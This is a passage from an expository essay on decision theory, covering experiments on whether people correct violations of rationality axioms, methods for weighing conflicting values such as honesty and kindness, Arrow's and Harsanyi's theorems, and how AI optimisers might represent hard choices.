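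The psychologists Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky published an early test in 1974. They asked 29 people to make hypothetical choices between lotteries, then gave those who had broken a rule of expected utility theory an argument for obeying it and those who had obeyed it an argument for breaking it. When they all chose again, breaking the rule was still the most common pattern.

### A pair of choices that breaks independence

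The rule was closely related to independence, one of the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms. Someone breaks independence if, for example, she chooses $10 for certain over an 80 per cent chance of $14, but then chooses a 20 per cent chance of $14 over a 25 per cent chance of $10.

The second choice is like having a 25 per cent chance of making the first choice and otherwise getting nothing, since a quarter of 80 per cent is 20 per cent. Independence therefore requires her to choose the $10 both times or the $14 both times. If nothing has a utility of 0 and $14 has a utility of 1, her first choice implies that $10 has a utility above 0.8. Her second implies that a quarter of that utility is less than 0.2, so $10 has a utility below 0.8.

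The case for revising her choices is that her decision in the second problem matters only if she gets past the 75 per cent chance of nothing, which would put her in exactly the position of the first problem. She might defend her original choices by saying that she would bitterly regret gambling away a certain $10, whereas in the second problem she would probably have won nothing anyway.

If the argument for independence persuades her, she can comply in two ways. She can switch to the 25 per cent chance of $10, which keeps the utility of $10 above 0.8, or give up the certain $10 in the first problem, which puts that utility below 0.8. Like the candidate with her three contracts, she has to decide which of her choices she trusts more. Keeping the certain $10 makes her a more cautious gambler than giving it up.

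Leonard Savage broke the rules of his own expected utility theory in 1952, when the economist Maurice Allais presented him with a similar pair of choices. On reflection he reversed his preference and wrote that he had "corrected an error". The philosopher John Broome has criticised arguments that assume people can come to meet the requirements of rationality by reasoning. Dietrich, Staras and Sugden (2020) examined the steps of Savage's reasoning and concluded that this criticism doesn't apply to it. So a person can apparently reason her way from breaking a rule to following it, but this doesn't show that other people would or should.

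Humphrey and Kruse (2024) repeated Slovic and Tversky's test with 147 people, each of whom played one of their chosen lotteries for real money. Each lottery had 100 tickets, and in each problem 75 of them paid the same whichever option a subject took. Under Savage's sure-thing principle, people should ignore such tickets. In the second problem of the example above, these 75 tickets pay nothing. If they paid $10 instead, she would be choosing between a certain $10 and a lottery with a 5 per cent chance of nothing. Under the principle, this change should not affect her choice.

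At first 60 of the subjects broke the rule, and 32 of these obeyed it after reading Savage's argument. But 33 of the 87 who had obeyed it broke it after reading Allais's argument, so the number who broke it rose only from 60 to 61. The violations had been split fairly evenly between the pattern Allais defended and its reverse, for which Humphrey and Kruse know of no good argument. Afterwards 50 of the 61 followed Allais's pattern. Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, count this among the evidence that violations of independence survive explanation, although both arguments persuaded many subjects to switch.

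### Asking people which rules they accept

In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) asked 110 people, mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University, whether they accepted each of six axioms as a general rule before showing them any of the lotteries. Coloured circles stood for the lotteries, and the subjects knew only that the prizes would lie between $0 and $30. For each axiom, they decided whether to let it determine their choices or to choose for themselves.

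Whether subjects accepted an axiom could affect what they earned, because accepting it meant giving up control over a choice between lotteries they had not yet seen. For example, if a random draw picked transitivity for payment, the subject chose between lotteries A and B and then between B and C. If she had accepted the axiom and chose A over B and B over C, she played A for money, because transitivity ranks A above C. If she had not accepted it, she chose between A and C herself.

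People might accept any rule an experimenter shows them. To check for this, Nielsen and Rehbeck also offered the opposite of each axiom. Under the opposite of transitivity, for instance, a person who chose lottery A over B and B over C gets C instead of A. Nielsen and Rehbeck added six meaningless rules so that subjects would be less likely to notice that each axiom was paired with its opposite.

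| Axiom | What it requires | Accepted it | Accepted its opposite | Broke it at least once, among those who accepted it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stochastic dominance | Choose the lottery with the better chance of winning more than any given amount | 90% | 9% | 85% |
| Consistency | If you choose A over B once, always do so | 85% | 5% | 46% |
| Transitivity | If you choose A over B and B over C, choose A over C | 83% | 11% | 43% |
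| Irrelevant alternatives | If you choose A from A, B and C, choose A from A and B | 83% | 12% | 38% |
| Independence | If you choose A over B, choose A mixed with C over B mixed equally with C | 83% | 14% | 75% |
| Branch independence | Do not change your choice between two mixtures when a part they share changes | 82% | 15% | 24% |

In Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment, accepting an axiom did not help people follow it. Subjects broke the axioms they had accepted on 30 per cent of occasions and those they had not accepted on 24 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The violation rates don't show which axiom is hardest to follow, because the researchers took their lottery questions from experiments that had already found violations, and they asked four questions about dominance but only one about branch independence.

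Nielsen and Rehbeck then showed the subjects each conflict on a single screen, with the axiom next to the choices that broke it and a short, neutral explanation. The person in the example would have seen that she had chosen the certain $10, and that under independence she would therefore have received the 25 per cent chance of $10. She could change either lottery choice, withdraw her acceptance of the axiom, do both or change nothing. Her revised answers could also count for payment.

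| Axiom | Number of violations | Kept both | Dropped the axiom | Changed choices to comply | Other changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | 52 | 13% | 0% | 79% | 8% |
| Irrelevant alternatives | 63 | 19% | 2% | 78% | 2% |
| Transitivity | 41 | 17% | 5% | 66% | 12% |
| Branch independence | 22 | 41% | 0% | 55% | 5% |
| Independence | 96 | 47% | 16% | 34% | 3% |
| Stochastic dominance | 194 | 49% | 21% | 29% | 1% |
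| All six axioms | 468 | 37% | 13% | 47% | 3% |
| All six opposites | 124 | 33% | 35% | 20% | 11% |

Nielsen and Rehbeck call a choice a mistake if the person changes it to fit an axiom they accept once they see the conflict. When subjects resolved a conflict between their lottery choices and an axiom, they changed the choices 79 per cent of the time and dropped the axiom otherwise. When they resolved a conflict with the opposite of an axiom, they changed their choices only 36 per cent of the time. Among people who had accepted both an axiom and its opposite and then gave up just one, 89 per cent gave up the opposite.

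The results differed widely between axioms. Subjects resolved most conflicts over consistency, transitivity and irrelevant alternatives by complying with the axiom. They did so in only about a third of conflicts over independence, and they left nearly half of those unchanged.

Some subjects may have kept both the rule and the choices that broke it because they were tired. Subjects left 31 per cent of conflicts unresolved at their first opportunity to revise choices for a given axiom and 40 per cent at their last. In a second version of the experiment, where choosing for oneself cost $1 and people faced more conflicts, the figure rose from 33 to 65 per cent. But someone can also have a reason to keep both, because she may accept a rule as a good general guide and still think that a particular case is an exception. She has then not finished correcting her preferences, and the procedure includes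 no method for doing so.

### Whether people correct a mistake or defer to the experimenter

A subject may change her answer because she sees that it was wrong or because she thinks the experimenter wants her to. Nielsen and Rehbeck tried to reduce the pressure to please the experimenter by reminding people that they had accepted the rule themselves and by making it as easy to drop the rule as to obey it. The opposite rules provide a further check, because nobody has a good reason to follow them. People who change their choices to fit one are probably confused or deferring to the rule.

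The check is worrying for independence because people treated its opposite in almost the same way. In an online experiment with 500 participants, Nielsen and Rehbeck tested only these two rules. When people had accepted independence and broken it, they changed their lottery choices in 31 per cent of cases and dropped the axiom in 24 per cent. For the opposite, the figures were 31 and 22 per cent. Nielsen and Rehbeck attribute the similarity partly to careless answers, and people who did worse on questions about the instructions were more likely to accept the opposite. If carelessness explains the similarity, the result does not prove deference, but the online experiment also gives no evidence that people who revised towards independence were correcting a mistake.

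The online participants also took a version of the Cognitive Reflection Test, which uses questions with tempting wrong answers. Participants with below-average scores changed their lottery choices to fit independence in 36 per cent of cases and dropped the axiom in 17 per cent. Those with above-average scores changed their choices in 27 per cent of cases and dropped the axiom in 30 per cent. Participants who changed their choices to fit the axiom made their first click after 28 seconds, compared with 41 seconds for those who dropped it. If people changed their choices because they had thought harder about the conflict, we would expect high scorers to do so more often, and those who did so to take longer.

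Nielsen and Rehbeck suggest that people may respond quickly because they strongly prefer the rule, or because they use it to settle choices they find difficult. One participant wrote that the choices that broke the rule had been the most troubling, and changed them all to follow it. This person may have used the rule to work out what they preferred or to avoid deciding.

Bayle and colleagues reanalysed the laboratory data and reproduced the original figures. They then weighted each person's record on each axiom equally, so that people with many violations would not dominate, and compared each axiom with its opposite. People revised towards the axiom significantly more than towards its opposite only for transitivity and irrelevant alternatives. The test was weak for some of the other axioms, because people violated the opposite of consistency only seven times and the opposite of branch independence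 only eight times.

Bayle and colleagues also ran a new online experiment on the irrelevant-alternatives axiom with 451 people. The axiom was accepted by 78 per cent and its opposite by 51 per cent, so many must have accepted both. People who had accepted the axiom and broken it corrected an average of 21 per cent of their violations by changing their lottery choices, compared with 7 per cent among people who had accepted and broken the opposite rule. General deference to rules cannot explain this difference, so some people did seem to recognise a mistake. But most violations of the axiom remained, even though it has one of the best records in the laboratory.

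In the laboratory, people who had accepted the independence axiom and broken it dropped it in only 16 per cent of cases. Bayle and colleagues conclude that violations are better understood as a rejection of the axiom, but their evidence doesn't establish this. They also suggest that people find mixtures of lotteries hard to think about and may not see the conflict even when someone points it out. This explanation fits better, and it means that some people neither correct a mistake nor reject the axiom, because they miss the conflict.

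### How many violations are intentional

Daniel Benjamin and his co-authors objected that Nielsen and Rehbeck's subjects saw the axioms in a simple and attractive form and heard no reason to break them. In *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026), Herweg, Hippel and colleagues changed the design to meet this objection. They left out the axioms' opposites, because an axiom may look better next to an absurd rule. They also displayed the lotteries so that people could see what they would have won with the other option. One of their problems appears below. Each column shows the probability of an event and the prizes it brings.

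| | 18% | 20% | 42% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First lottery | €0 | €30 | €9 | €0 |
| Second lottery | €9 | €9 | €0 | €30 |

Both lotteries offer a 20 per cent chance of €30, but the first has a 62 per cent chance of paying at least €9 and the second only 58 per cent. Stochastic dominance therefore requires people to take the first. But in the last column the first lottery pays nothing while the second pays €30, and someone who fears regretting that outcome may take the second even knowing that this breaks the rule.

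The wish to avoid regret can also produce a cycle. Another of their problems had three lotteries. A gave a 40 per cent chance of €24 and otherwise €5, B gave a 70 per cent chance of €14 and otherwise €3, and C gave €9 for certain. Someone may choose B over A for fear of getting €5 when she could have had €14, and C over B for fear of getting €3 when she could have had €9. But she may then choose A over C for fear of getting €9 when she could have had €24. In an earlier experiment that used half these amounts, in pounds, 21 per cent of subjects chose in this way.

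Herweg and colleagues recruited 237 people in Bonn for the main experiment and tested dominance, transitivity, consistency and branch independence, but not independence itself. The share of participants who accepted an axiom ranged from 83 per cent for dominance to 40 per cent for branch independence. Each participant then reviewed all their choices for each axiom together, whether or not they had accepted the axiom or ever broken it.

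Herweg and colleagues report that roughly 70 per cent of violations were intentional, but this counts only the clear cases. They tested 237 people on four axioms, which gave 948 records, each covering one person's behaviour on one axiom. In 59 per cent of these, the person never broke the axiom. They counted a violation as a mistake if the person ended up accepting the axiom and obeying it, and as intentional if the person ended up rejecting it and still breaking it. By these definitions, 167 records were intentional violations and 73 were mistakes. The other records were ambiguous, for example because someone kept both the axiom and the choices that broke it. Of the roughly 380 records in which someone broke an axiom at the start, about 44 per cent were clearly intentional violations, 19 per cent were clearly mistakes and the rest were unclear.

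The 70 per cent also includes people who never accepted the axiom, who may have good reasons for their choices but have no conflict with an accepted rule to correct. When Herweg and colleagues considered only people who had accepted the axiom at the start, intentional violations fell to 13 per cent of the clear cases for dominance, between 43 and 45 per cent for transitivity and consistency, and 63 per cent for branch independence. So people who accepted dominance and broke it mostly agreed that they had made a mistake, while for the other three axioms there was no significant difference between how often violations were mistakes and how often they were intentional.

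How the lotteries were displayed also mattered. Herweg and colleagues gave another 112 people the same problems as plain lists of prizes and chances, without showing which prizes went together. None of them broke dominance, probably because the better lottery was now easy to spot. For the other three axioms, most of the clear cases were still intentional.

Together, the experiments suggest that people who accept dominance, transitivity or irrelevant alternatives often have some reason of their own to correct their violations. The case for correcting violations is weakest for independence and branch independence, where people sometimes stand by their reasons for breaking the rule after reflection.

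### Why these experiments say little about conflicting values

All these experiments used lotteries over money. More money is better for every subject, so the only conflict was between larger prizes and better chances of winning them, though regret may have complicated the choice. No subject had to weigh honesty against kindness, as people do in experiments on moral judgement.

None of the six axioms requires a person to have a preference between every two options, but subjects had to pick a lottery each time, even if they had no preference. Nielsen and Rehbeck acknowledge that their experiment cannot identify indifference or a wish to randomise. It cannot identify preferential gaps either. A subject with a gap between two lotteries might pick one on Monday and the other on Tuesday, and so appear to break consistency even though her preferences had not changed.

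Suppose the woman who could not rank accountancy against clowning took part in such an experiment. Forced to choose, she picks clowning at $50,000 over accountancy at $70,000, and later picks accountancy at $69,000 over the same clowning job. By transitivity, she would then prefer accountancy at $69,000 to the same job at $70,000. She would see that this is absurd and could fix it by changing either pick, and the experimenter would record a corrected mistake. But neither pick expressed a preference, and after changing one she would be as undecided between the two careers as before.

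## Combining several values by weighing them

When two values favour different options, a person can score each option on each value, weight the scores by how much each value matters, and add them up. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists this as one of five common ways of handling conflicting preferences. Utilitarian philosophers add up imaginary units called utiles, while economists who do cost-benefit analysis add up sums of money. Both methods produce a single ranking of all the scored options. But somebody has to supply the weights, and people often disagree about them or cannot name them.

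### One weight or a range of weights

A woman's friend has asked what she thinks of his first novel, which bored her. She can tell him so (option A) or praise the two good chapters and keep quiet about the rest (option B). On scales from 0 to 10, A scores 8 for honesty and 3 for kindness, and B scores 2 for honesty and 7 for kindness. If V1 is an option's honesty score, V2 its kindness score and w the weight of honesty, from 0 to 1, the option's overall utility is

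U = wV1 + (1 − w)V2.

Option A scores 3 + 5w and option B scores 7 − 5w, so A ranks higher when w is above 0.4 and B ranks higher when w is below it. At 0.4 both score 5 and she is indifferent. Any fixed weight gives her a utility function, and so a single ranking.

The weight sets the rate at which she trades honesty for kindness. By choosing A over B, she gains six points of honesty and loses four of kindness, which is worthwhile if a point of honesty is worth more than two-thirds of a point of kindness. The weight therefore depends on the scales. If she scored honesty out of 20, A would have 16 points and B would have 4, and A would win whenever w exceeded 0.25. Someone who thinks that honesty and kindness matter equally still has to decide how much honesty equals how much kindness before she can set a weight.

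Adding the scores also assumes that a point of kindness is worth the same however honest the option is. The encyclopedia notes that adding requires strong assumptions like this one, which is doubtful here because praise will comfort the novelist only if he believes it. A more complicated formula could allow for this. The patient, for example, multiplied years of life by their quality rather than adding the two. But any such formula still needs numbers that set how much of one value makes up for a loss of the other.

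Now suppose the woman can say only that w is between 0.3 and 0.5. She prefers one option to another if it scores higher at every weight in that range. The table adds a slightly more honest version of A, in which she also admits that she skipped a chapter, and option C, a vague mixture of praise and criticism.

| Option | Honesty | Kindness | Utility at w = 0.3 | Utility at w = 0.4 | Utility at w = 0.5 |
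|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 3 | 4.5 | 5.0 | 5.5 |
| B | 2 | 7 | 5.5 | 5.0 | 4.5 |
| A, slightly improved | 8.5 | 3 | 4.65 | 5.2 | 5.75 |
| C | 4.8 | 4.8 | 4.8 | 4.8 | 4.8 |

She has no preference between A and B, because B scores higher at a weight of 0.3 and A scores higher at 0.5. The improved A scores higher than the original at every weight but still lower than B at 0.3, so she also has no preference between the improved A and B, which makes this a preferential gap.

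If she found a gentler way to deliver the same verdict and raised A's kindness from 3 to 4.5, A would beat B throughout the range. Raising its honesty instead would not be enough, since even a perfect 10 for honesty would give A a score of only 5.1 at the lower weight.

### What happens with rankings alone

The woman may feel that scores out of 10 are a pretence and that she can only rank her options on each value. She could then treat the values as voters and prefer whichever of two options ranks higher on most of them. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet found that a majority can prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, even when every voter has a consistent ranking. The mathematician Kenneth May applied the idea to a single person in *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns* (1954), where he argued that people who judge by several criteria will sometimes have circular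 preferences.

In his experiment, which the decision theorist Peter Fishburn describes, 62 college students chose between three imaginary marriage partners, two at a time.

| Partner | Intelligence | Looks | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | Very intelligent | Plain | Well off |
| Y | Intelligent | Very good-looking | Poor |
| Z | Fairly intelligent | Good-looking | Rich |

X beats Y on intelligence and wealth, Y beats Z on intelligence and looks, and Z beats X on looks and wealth. A student who chose by counting criteria would therefore prefer X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. Giving the criteria unequal votes, say 40, 30 and 30 per cent, would not remove the cycle, because any two would still outvote the third. The cycle disappears only if one criterion can outvote the other two together, and that criterion then decides every comparison.

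May observed circular choices and concluded that in many economic situations utility theory cannot represent people's preferences even approximately. Later researchers have been more cautious. *Risky decision making* points out that claims of intransitive preferences had not accounted for people switching between several transitive rankings. A student who cared more about looks when answering the second question than the first could make circular choices even if their preferences were transitive at every moment.

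Wang, He and He (2021), in *Transitive mate preferences*, had participants choose repeatedly between pairs of potential partners for short-term and long-term relationships. Cycles were rare, and four models that assume transitive preferences explained the choices better than four that do not. But Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, found that a cycle could be the most common pattern when they designed lotteries to produce one. They used a mathematical paradox in which one lottery will probably pay more than a second, the second more than a third, and the third more than the first. Someone who always takes the lottery that will probably pay more is in effect counting the possible draws in which each lottery wins. So counting can lead people into cycles, though they seem to count less often than May supposed.

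Fishburn thinks that reasonable people sometimes have cyclic preferences that reflect their true feelings, and that decision theorists are wrong to be so averse to them. One of the formulas he describes for representing such preferences takes the difference between two options on each value, transforms these differences and adds up the results. If every difference counts in proportion to its size, this is just a weighted sum and no cycle can occur. A cycle becomes possible when, for instance, large differences count for disproportionately more than small ones. Majority voting ignores the size of the differences, so a student who used it would let a slight advantage in wealth count for as much as a great advantage in intelligence.

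### Arrow's theorem within one person

In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no rule for combining voters' rankings into one can meet a short list of reasonable conditions when there are at least three options. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Steedman and Krause (1986) proved a similar result for the different aspects of one person's choice. So a person may have a complete and transitive ranking for each of her values and still have no acceptable way of combining those rankings into one.

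The table gives Arrow's conditions as they apply to value dimensions. Any five of them can hold together, but not all six.

| Condition | What it requires | A rule that gives it up |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted rankings | The rule works whatever rankings the dimensions supply | Majority voting, used only where no cycle can arise |
| Unanimity | An option that ranks higher on every dimension ranks higher overall | Alphabetical order |
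| Irrelevant alternatives | The overall order of two options depends only on how each dimension ranks those two | Points for each place in a ranking |
| No dictator | No single dimension decides every comparison in which it favours one option | Honesty first, with kindness only to break ties |
| Transitivity | The overall ranking is transitive | Majority voting, used everywhere |
| Completeness | The overall ranking covers every pair | Preferring an option only if it is at least as good on every dimension and better on one |

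Arrow's condition on irrelevant alternatives limits the information that a rule may use. It is different from the axiom of the same name that Nielsen and Rehbeck tested.

Some of these ways around the problem are worse than others. Ranking the options alphabetically ignores the person's values. Putting honesty first gives a full ranking, but she would have to tell a cruel truth to avoid the tiniest fib. Restricting the rankings works in some cases. For example, majority voting produces no cycle if the options form a line from bluntest to gentlest and each of an odd number of dimensions has a best point on it, with options ranking lower the further they lie from that point in either direction. But a person cannot make her values line up this way.

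Giving points for rank on each criterion is more attractive, but the order of two options can then depend on which other options are included. With three points for first place, two for second and one for third, X, Y and Z all get six points, so the cycle becomes a tie. Suppose a fourth partner is added who ranks immediately below X on every criterion, and first place now earns four points. X gets 9, Z gets 8, Y gets 7 and the fourth partner gets 6. Z now ranks above Y, although neither has changed and nobody would choose the fourth partner over X.

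The economist David Pearce is willing to give up Arrow's condition on irrelevant alternatives. In *Individual and Social Welfare*, Pearce (2021) calls it an unfortunate idea that came from applying logical positivism to economics without enough reflection. He was writing about society, but his complaint has some force for a single person too. The number of places between two options in a ranking may be weak evidence of how far apart they are, and Arrow's condition forbids using it. The evidence is weak because the number of places between Z and Y depends on which other partners happen to be on the list.

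A weighted sum uses how far apart the options are on each value. *The Solution to Arrow's Problem* quotes an economist's formulation of Arrow's theorem, which explicitly assumes that individual welfare comes only in rankings that nobody can compare with one another. The woman has more than rankings, and the theorem does not apply to her, if she can say that A is six points more honest than B and only four points less kind, and can also make the comparison she found difficult, between points of honesty and points of kindness.

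### What Harsanyi's theorem leaves open

A 1955 theorem by the economist John Harsanyi seems to offer more. Harsanyi was combining the preferences of different people, but the same mathematics applies to one person's different values. The theorem has three premises. First, the ranking on each value dimension must cover lotteries as well as outcomes that are certain, and must meet the von Neumann-Morgenstern conditions. Second, the person's overall ranking must meet them too. Third, the overall ranking must respect unanimity: if two lotteries are equally good on every dimension, they are equally good overall, and if one is at least as good on every dimension and better on some, it is better overall. It follows that the person's overall utility is a weighted sum of the utilities on the separate dimensions.

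The proof is short when there are two values. If two lotteries have the same expected honesty and the same expected kindness, unanimity makes them equally good overall, so overall utility can depend only on those two expected scores. When she mixes two lotteries in any proportion, she averages their expected scores in that proportion, and under expected utility theory she must average their overall utilities in the same way. Only a linear formula does this, so overall utility must be some number times honesty, plus some number times kindness, plus a constant. Unanimity about improvements makes both multipliers positive, and rescaling them to add up to 1 gives w and 1 − w.

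The proof does not determine w. The woman would satisfy every premise whether she gave honesty a weight of 0.1 or 0.9. One further judgement would be enough to determine it. If she were indifferent between A and B, for example, we could infer that w was 0.4. But she wanted the weight so that she could compare A with B, so this method works only if she can already make some other comparison of the same kind with more confidence.

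The premises also require the woman to be indifferent between a coin toss that decides between A and B and an act that is certain to score 5 for both honesty and kindness. This follows from unanimity, because the toss has an expected score of 5 for each value. She might object that the toss guarantees that she will do badly by one of her values, whereas the moderate act does not. A defender of the theorem can answer that the scores should already reflect how bad it is to do badly by a value. If a score of 2 for honesty understates how bad an outcome is, the score should have been lower. But this answer relies even more on the scores, which have to rank gambles on honesty and gambles on kindness before anyone compares honesty with kindness.

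If the woman keeps every weight from 0.3 to 0.5, she has a set of utility functions, as the cocoa drinker does. Her overall preferences then satisfy all of Harsanyi's premises except completeness. So the range narrows to a single weight only because the theorem assumes completeness.

### Keeping every weighting that she has not ruled out

The philosopher Isaac Levi developed a method for people who have to act before they have decided how to weight their values. London and Mohseni (2025) summarise his 1990 account in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*. A person first identifies the values that bear on her choice and considers every way of weighting them, including those that give all the weight to one value. She then discards the weightings she has reason to reject. An option is admissible if it is best, or tied for best, under at least one of the remaining weightings.

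The woman with the novelist friend starts with every weight w from 0 to 1. She rejects weights below 0.3, because with those she would lie to spare people the slightest embarrassment, and weights above 0.5, because with those she would be needlessly harsh. A is admissible because it is best at 0.5, and B because it is best at 0.3. The vague option C is not admissible, because it scores 4.8 at every weight and the better of A and B always scores at least 5, although neither A nor B alone beats C at every weight.

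Levi's test is stricter than one that discards an option only if a single rival beats it throughout the range, and no utility function can reproduce its results. If she had to choose between A and C alone, both would be admissible, because C scores higher than A at 0.3. Adding B rules out C but leaves A admissible. An agent who maximised a utility function would find both A and C acceptable only if she valued them equally, so adding B would rule out both or neither.

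When several options remain admissible, she consults a second-order value, which applies only to the choice among them. For instance, she might prefer the option that is easier to put right later, and choose B because she can criticise the novel next week but can't take the criticism back. If second-order values conflict as well, she repeats the procedure with them. Levi does not guarantee that only one option will remain.

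According to London and Mohseni, Levi gives two reasons why a person may not have a single weighting of her values. She may lack the time to reconcile them, or there may be no unique rate of exchange between them. London and Mohseni add a third reason, that some ethical theories forbid the comparison. On a Kantian view, setting a price on a person violates her dignity even if it is possible to name one. More time could help only in the first case. Levi's method leads to the same advice in the first two cases, since in both it uses whatever weightings remain. It fits the third badly, because a Kantian of this kind thinks no price is acceptable. London and Mohseni also criticise Levi for treating inquiry as a search for weights among fixed values, when it may change how a person understands both the values and the options.

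### Two ways of optimising for several objectives

Engineers face the same problem when they build a system that has to pursue several objectives. Kangyu Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, divides their methods into two kinds. In scalarised optimisation, the system combines the objectives in a single formula, often a weighted sum, and picks the option with the best score. In Pareto optimisation, it discards any option if another is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. The remaining options form the Pareto front, and moving from one to another always means doing worse on at least one objective.

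Wang's example of a fixed weighted sum is the software that plans a self-driving car's path. At each moment it scores possible paths for safety, comfort, progress, position in the lane and energy use, and picks the path with the best total. Engineers adjust the weights until the car performs reliably in test scenarios, and nobody claims that the resulting weights amount to a defensible view of how to distribute risk among people on the road.

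His example of the Pareto front concerns donated livers. Sharing them over a wider area gives the sickest patients a better chance of getting one, but the longer journeys can damage the organs. Bertsimas and colleagues simulated hundreds of policies with historical data from the United States. For each policy they recorded total deaths, differences in access between regions, the distance organs travelled and how transplants were distributed between more and less urgent cases. They could eliminate the policies that another policy beat, but left the choice among the rest to policymakers.

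Wang argues that neither a fixed sum nor the Pareto front can identify a choice between options separated by a preferential gap. He calls this the Identification Problem. With a fixed sum, one option has a higher total or the totals are equal, so gaps cannot appear. The Pareto front leaves some pairs of options unranked, but a pair can be unranked without a gap between the options. His example is a choice between preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake. Both options are on the front because only the second includes cake, yet nobody would find the choice hard.

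The front does not distinguish gaps from indifference either. Wang compares a bundle of three apples and four oranges with a bundle of one apple and seven oranges. One shopper may be indifferent between them, while another may have a gap. Both bundles are on the front for both shoppers, because the front depends only on which bundle has more of each fruit.

He also considers whether randomness in a system's behaviour could reveal a gap. If a system chooses each of two options half the time, that may be a sign that it finds the choice harder than a system that picks one of them nine times out of ten. It can also mean that the options are equally good, or that the system lacks information about them.

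According to Wang, the problem matters most when people want a system to act on several human values. He imagines ethicists who have no doubts or disagreements about which values count, and who all agree that no exact set of weights is correct. A system with fixed weights misrepresents their view, because it always ranks one of any two options higher or ranks them as equal.

### Testing the argument on a system with a range of weights

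A fixed sum and the Pareto front are opposite extremes of the same method. A fixed sum uses one weight, while the Pareto front in effect uses every weight from 0 to 1, because one option is at least as good as another on both values exactly when its weighted sum is at least as high at all of those weights. Levi's method and the woman's range from 0.3 to 0.5 lie in between, and Wang's argument against the extremes does not apply to these intermediate cases.

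Wang's own remedy, which is of this intermediate kind, is a system of many models with slightly different weights that prefers one option to another only if every model ranks it higher. He takes the idea from Hájek and Rabinowicz, who compare a person's acceptable rankings to the members of a jury. With one model at 0.3 and another at 0.5, the system would have no preference between A and B, even if A were slightly improved. It would still prefer saving lives to eating cake, as long as none of its models gave cake an absurd weight. Wang's claim that AI agents designed as optimisers cannot identify hard choices is therefore true only of systems that optimise in one of his two ways. Each model in his remedy is an optimiser, and the system detects the gap by comparing their results.

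The remedy has a drawback that Wang does not discuss. If two models give honesty different weights and two options score equally under both, the options must have the same score for honesty and the same score for kindness. Such a system can therefore be indifferent only between options that are alike in both respects. It could not represent the shopper who is indifferent between the two bundles of fruit and has a gap elsewhere, unless it used a fixed rate between apples and oranges and a range of weights for something else, such as the taste of fruit against its price.

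Wang distinguishes his proposal from robust optimisation, in which engineers look for an option that does acceptably well across a range of possible weights. One difference he gives is that robust optimisation uses continuous ranges, while his system uses a set of separate models. With two values and a weighted sum, this doesn't affect which options the system prefers, because the advantage of one option over another changes linearly with w. If the advantage is positive at 0.3 and at 0.5, it is positive everywhere between them.

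How the system uses the range matters much more. A common rule in robust optimisation is to choose the option with the best worst case. A and B both have a worst case of 4.5, so a system following this rule would treat them as equal. The improved A has a worst case of 4.65, so the system would choose it over B. A slight improvement settles the choice, as it does when a system is indifferent between two options. Two systems can therefore have the same range of weights, but only the one that requires the weights to agree will have a gap.

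Wang also distinguishes his proposal from robust optimisation by what the range of weights means. Robust optimisation assumes that there is a correct weight which the engineers do not know, while Wang assumes that there isn't one. This matters to anyone deciding whether to investigate further, but it doesn't change the calculation, because models at 0.3 and 0.5 rank A and B differently in either case. A system that keeps a range of weights can therefore distinguish a gap from indifference, but its results alone do not show whether there is a gap or the engineers simply don't know the right weight.

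Someone who cannot name a single weight may be no better at naming the two limits of a range, and whether there is a gap can depend on where she puts them. If the woman's lower limit were 0.41 instead of 0.3, for example, she would prefer A.

A system that correctly identified the gap would still have to choose or leave the choice to someone else. Wang uses the term "Resolution Problem" for the inability of present systems to form a new preference by deliberating.

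### Why an optimiser cannot choose its own weights

If the optimiser also chose the weights, it would get the highest total by choosing A and giving honesty a weight of 1, because A's 8 for honesty is the highest score that either option has on either value. Honesty would then count for everything merely because A happens to be very honest. If the friend's novel were a little better, B could be kinder and score 9 for kindness, and kindness would count for everything instead. If the woman then doubled the honesty scale, honesty would count for everything again.

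The optimiser could choose weights sensibly if it had a further standard for judging them, such as agreement with the woman's past choices. If she once chose an act like A over an act like B, that suggests a weight of at least 0.4. But she may have picked arbitrarily, as people with a gap do when an experimenter makes them choose. Or, as Wang points out, she may have come to prefer the option only by thinking about the choice. In both cases, the choice does not reveal a weight that she already had.

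Her choices may not fit a single weight. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that people often weigh values intuitively, case by case, which is practical but gives them no efficient way to stay consistent. Some of the writers it discusses go further and hold that people construct their overall preferences when asked for them. If they are right, the woman's past choices may not reflect any settled weight that an optimiser could find. If she does weigh honesty against kindness in a stable way, her judgements about many different cases should fit a single formula, and one could work out the weight from them.

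## Whether moral judgements already follow one ranking

In *A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent*, Guzmán, Barbato and colleagues (2022) gave people many versions of a wartime dilemma to see whether they weigh conflicting moral values consistently. The researchers think people have evolved a mental system that ranks a dilemma's possible outcomes from most to least right and picks the highest-ranked one available.

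### The war dilemma

Subjects imagined that two countries, A and B, had been at war for years, that A was now certain to win, and that they themselves belonged to neither country. If A fights only B's army, many soldiers on both sides will die. If it bombs B's cities, it will kill civilians, but B will surrender sooner and fewer soldiers will die. In one scenario, 6 million soldiers will die if A drops no bombs, and almost none will die if it kills 4 million civilians. A can also choose an option in between, where about six fewer soldiers die for every four civilians it kills. Subjects chose the combination of deaths that felt morally right.

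Most experiments on moral dilemmas allow only two answers, such as pushing a man in front of a runaway trolley to save five others or leaving the five to die. In the war dilemma, people could also compromise by killing some of the civilians to save some of the soldiers.

Guzmán and colleagues recruited 1,745 American adults online and gave each of them 21 scenarios. Between 2 and 7 million soldiers were at risk, and each civilian death saved between 1.17 and 7 soldiers. Six of the scenarios offered only the two extremes. Everyone went through the scenarios twice, with one fact about the war changed. In the basic version, or frame, the civilians had opposed the war and the soldiers were conscripts. In the other frame, either the civilians had supported the war or the soldiers had volunteered.

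Seventy-one per cent of subjects compromised in at least one frame. These compromises were rarely accidental, since 85 per cent of those who compromised in a frame did so at least three times. This is evidence against the psychologist Joshua Greene's theory that people feel an emotional alarm against harming the innocent and use reasoning to count the lives saved. Greene and Fiery Cushman suggested that people cannot trade off this alarm against anything else. If that were right, people would choose one extreme or the other and would never feel that a compromise was right.

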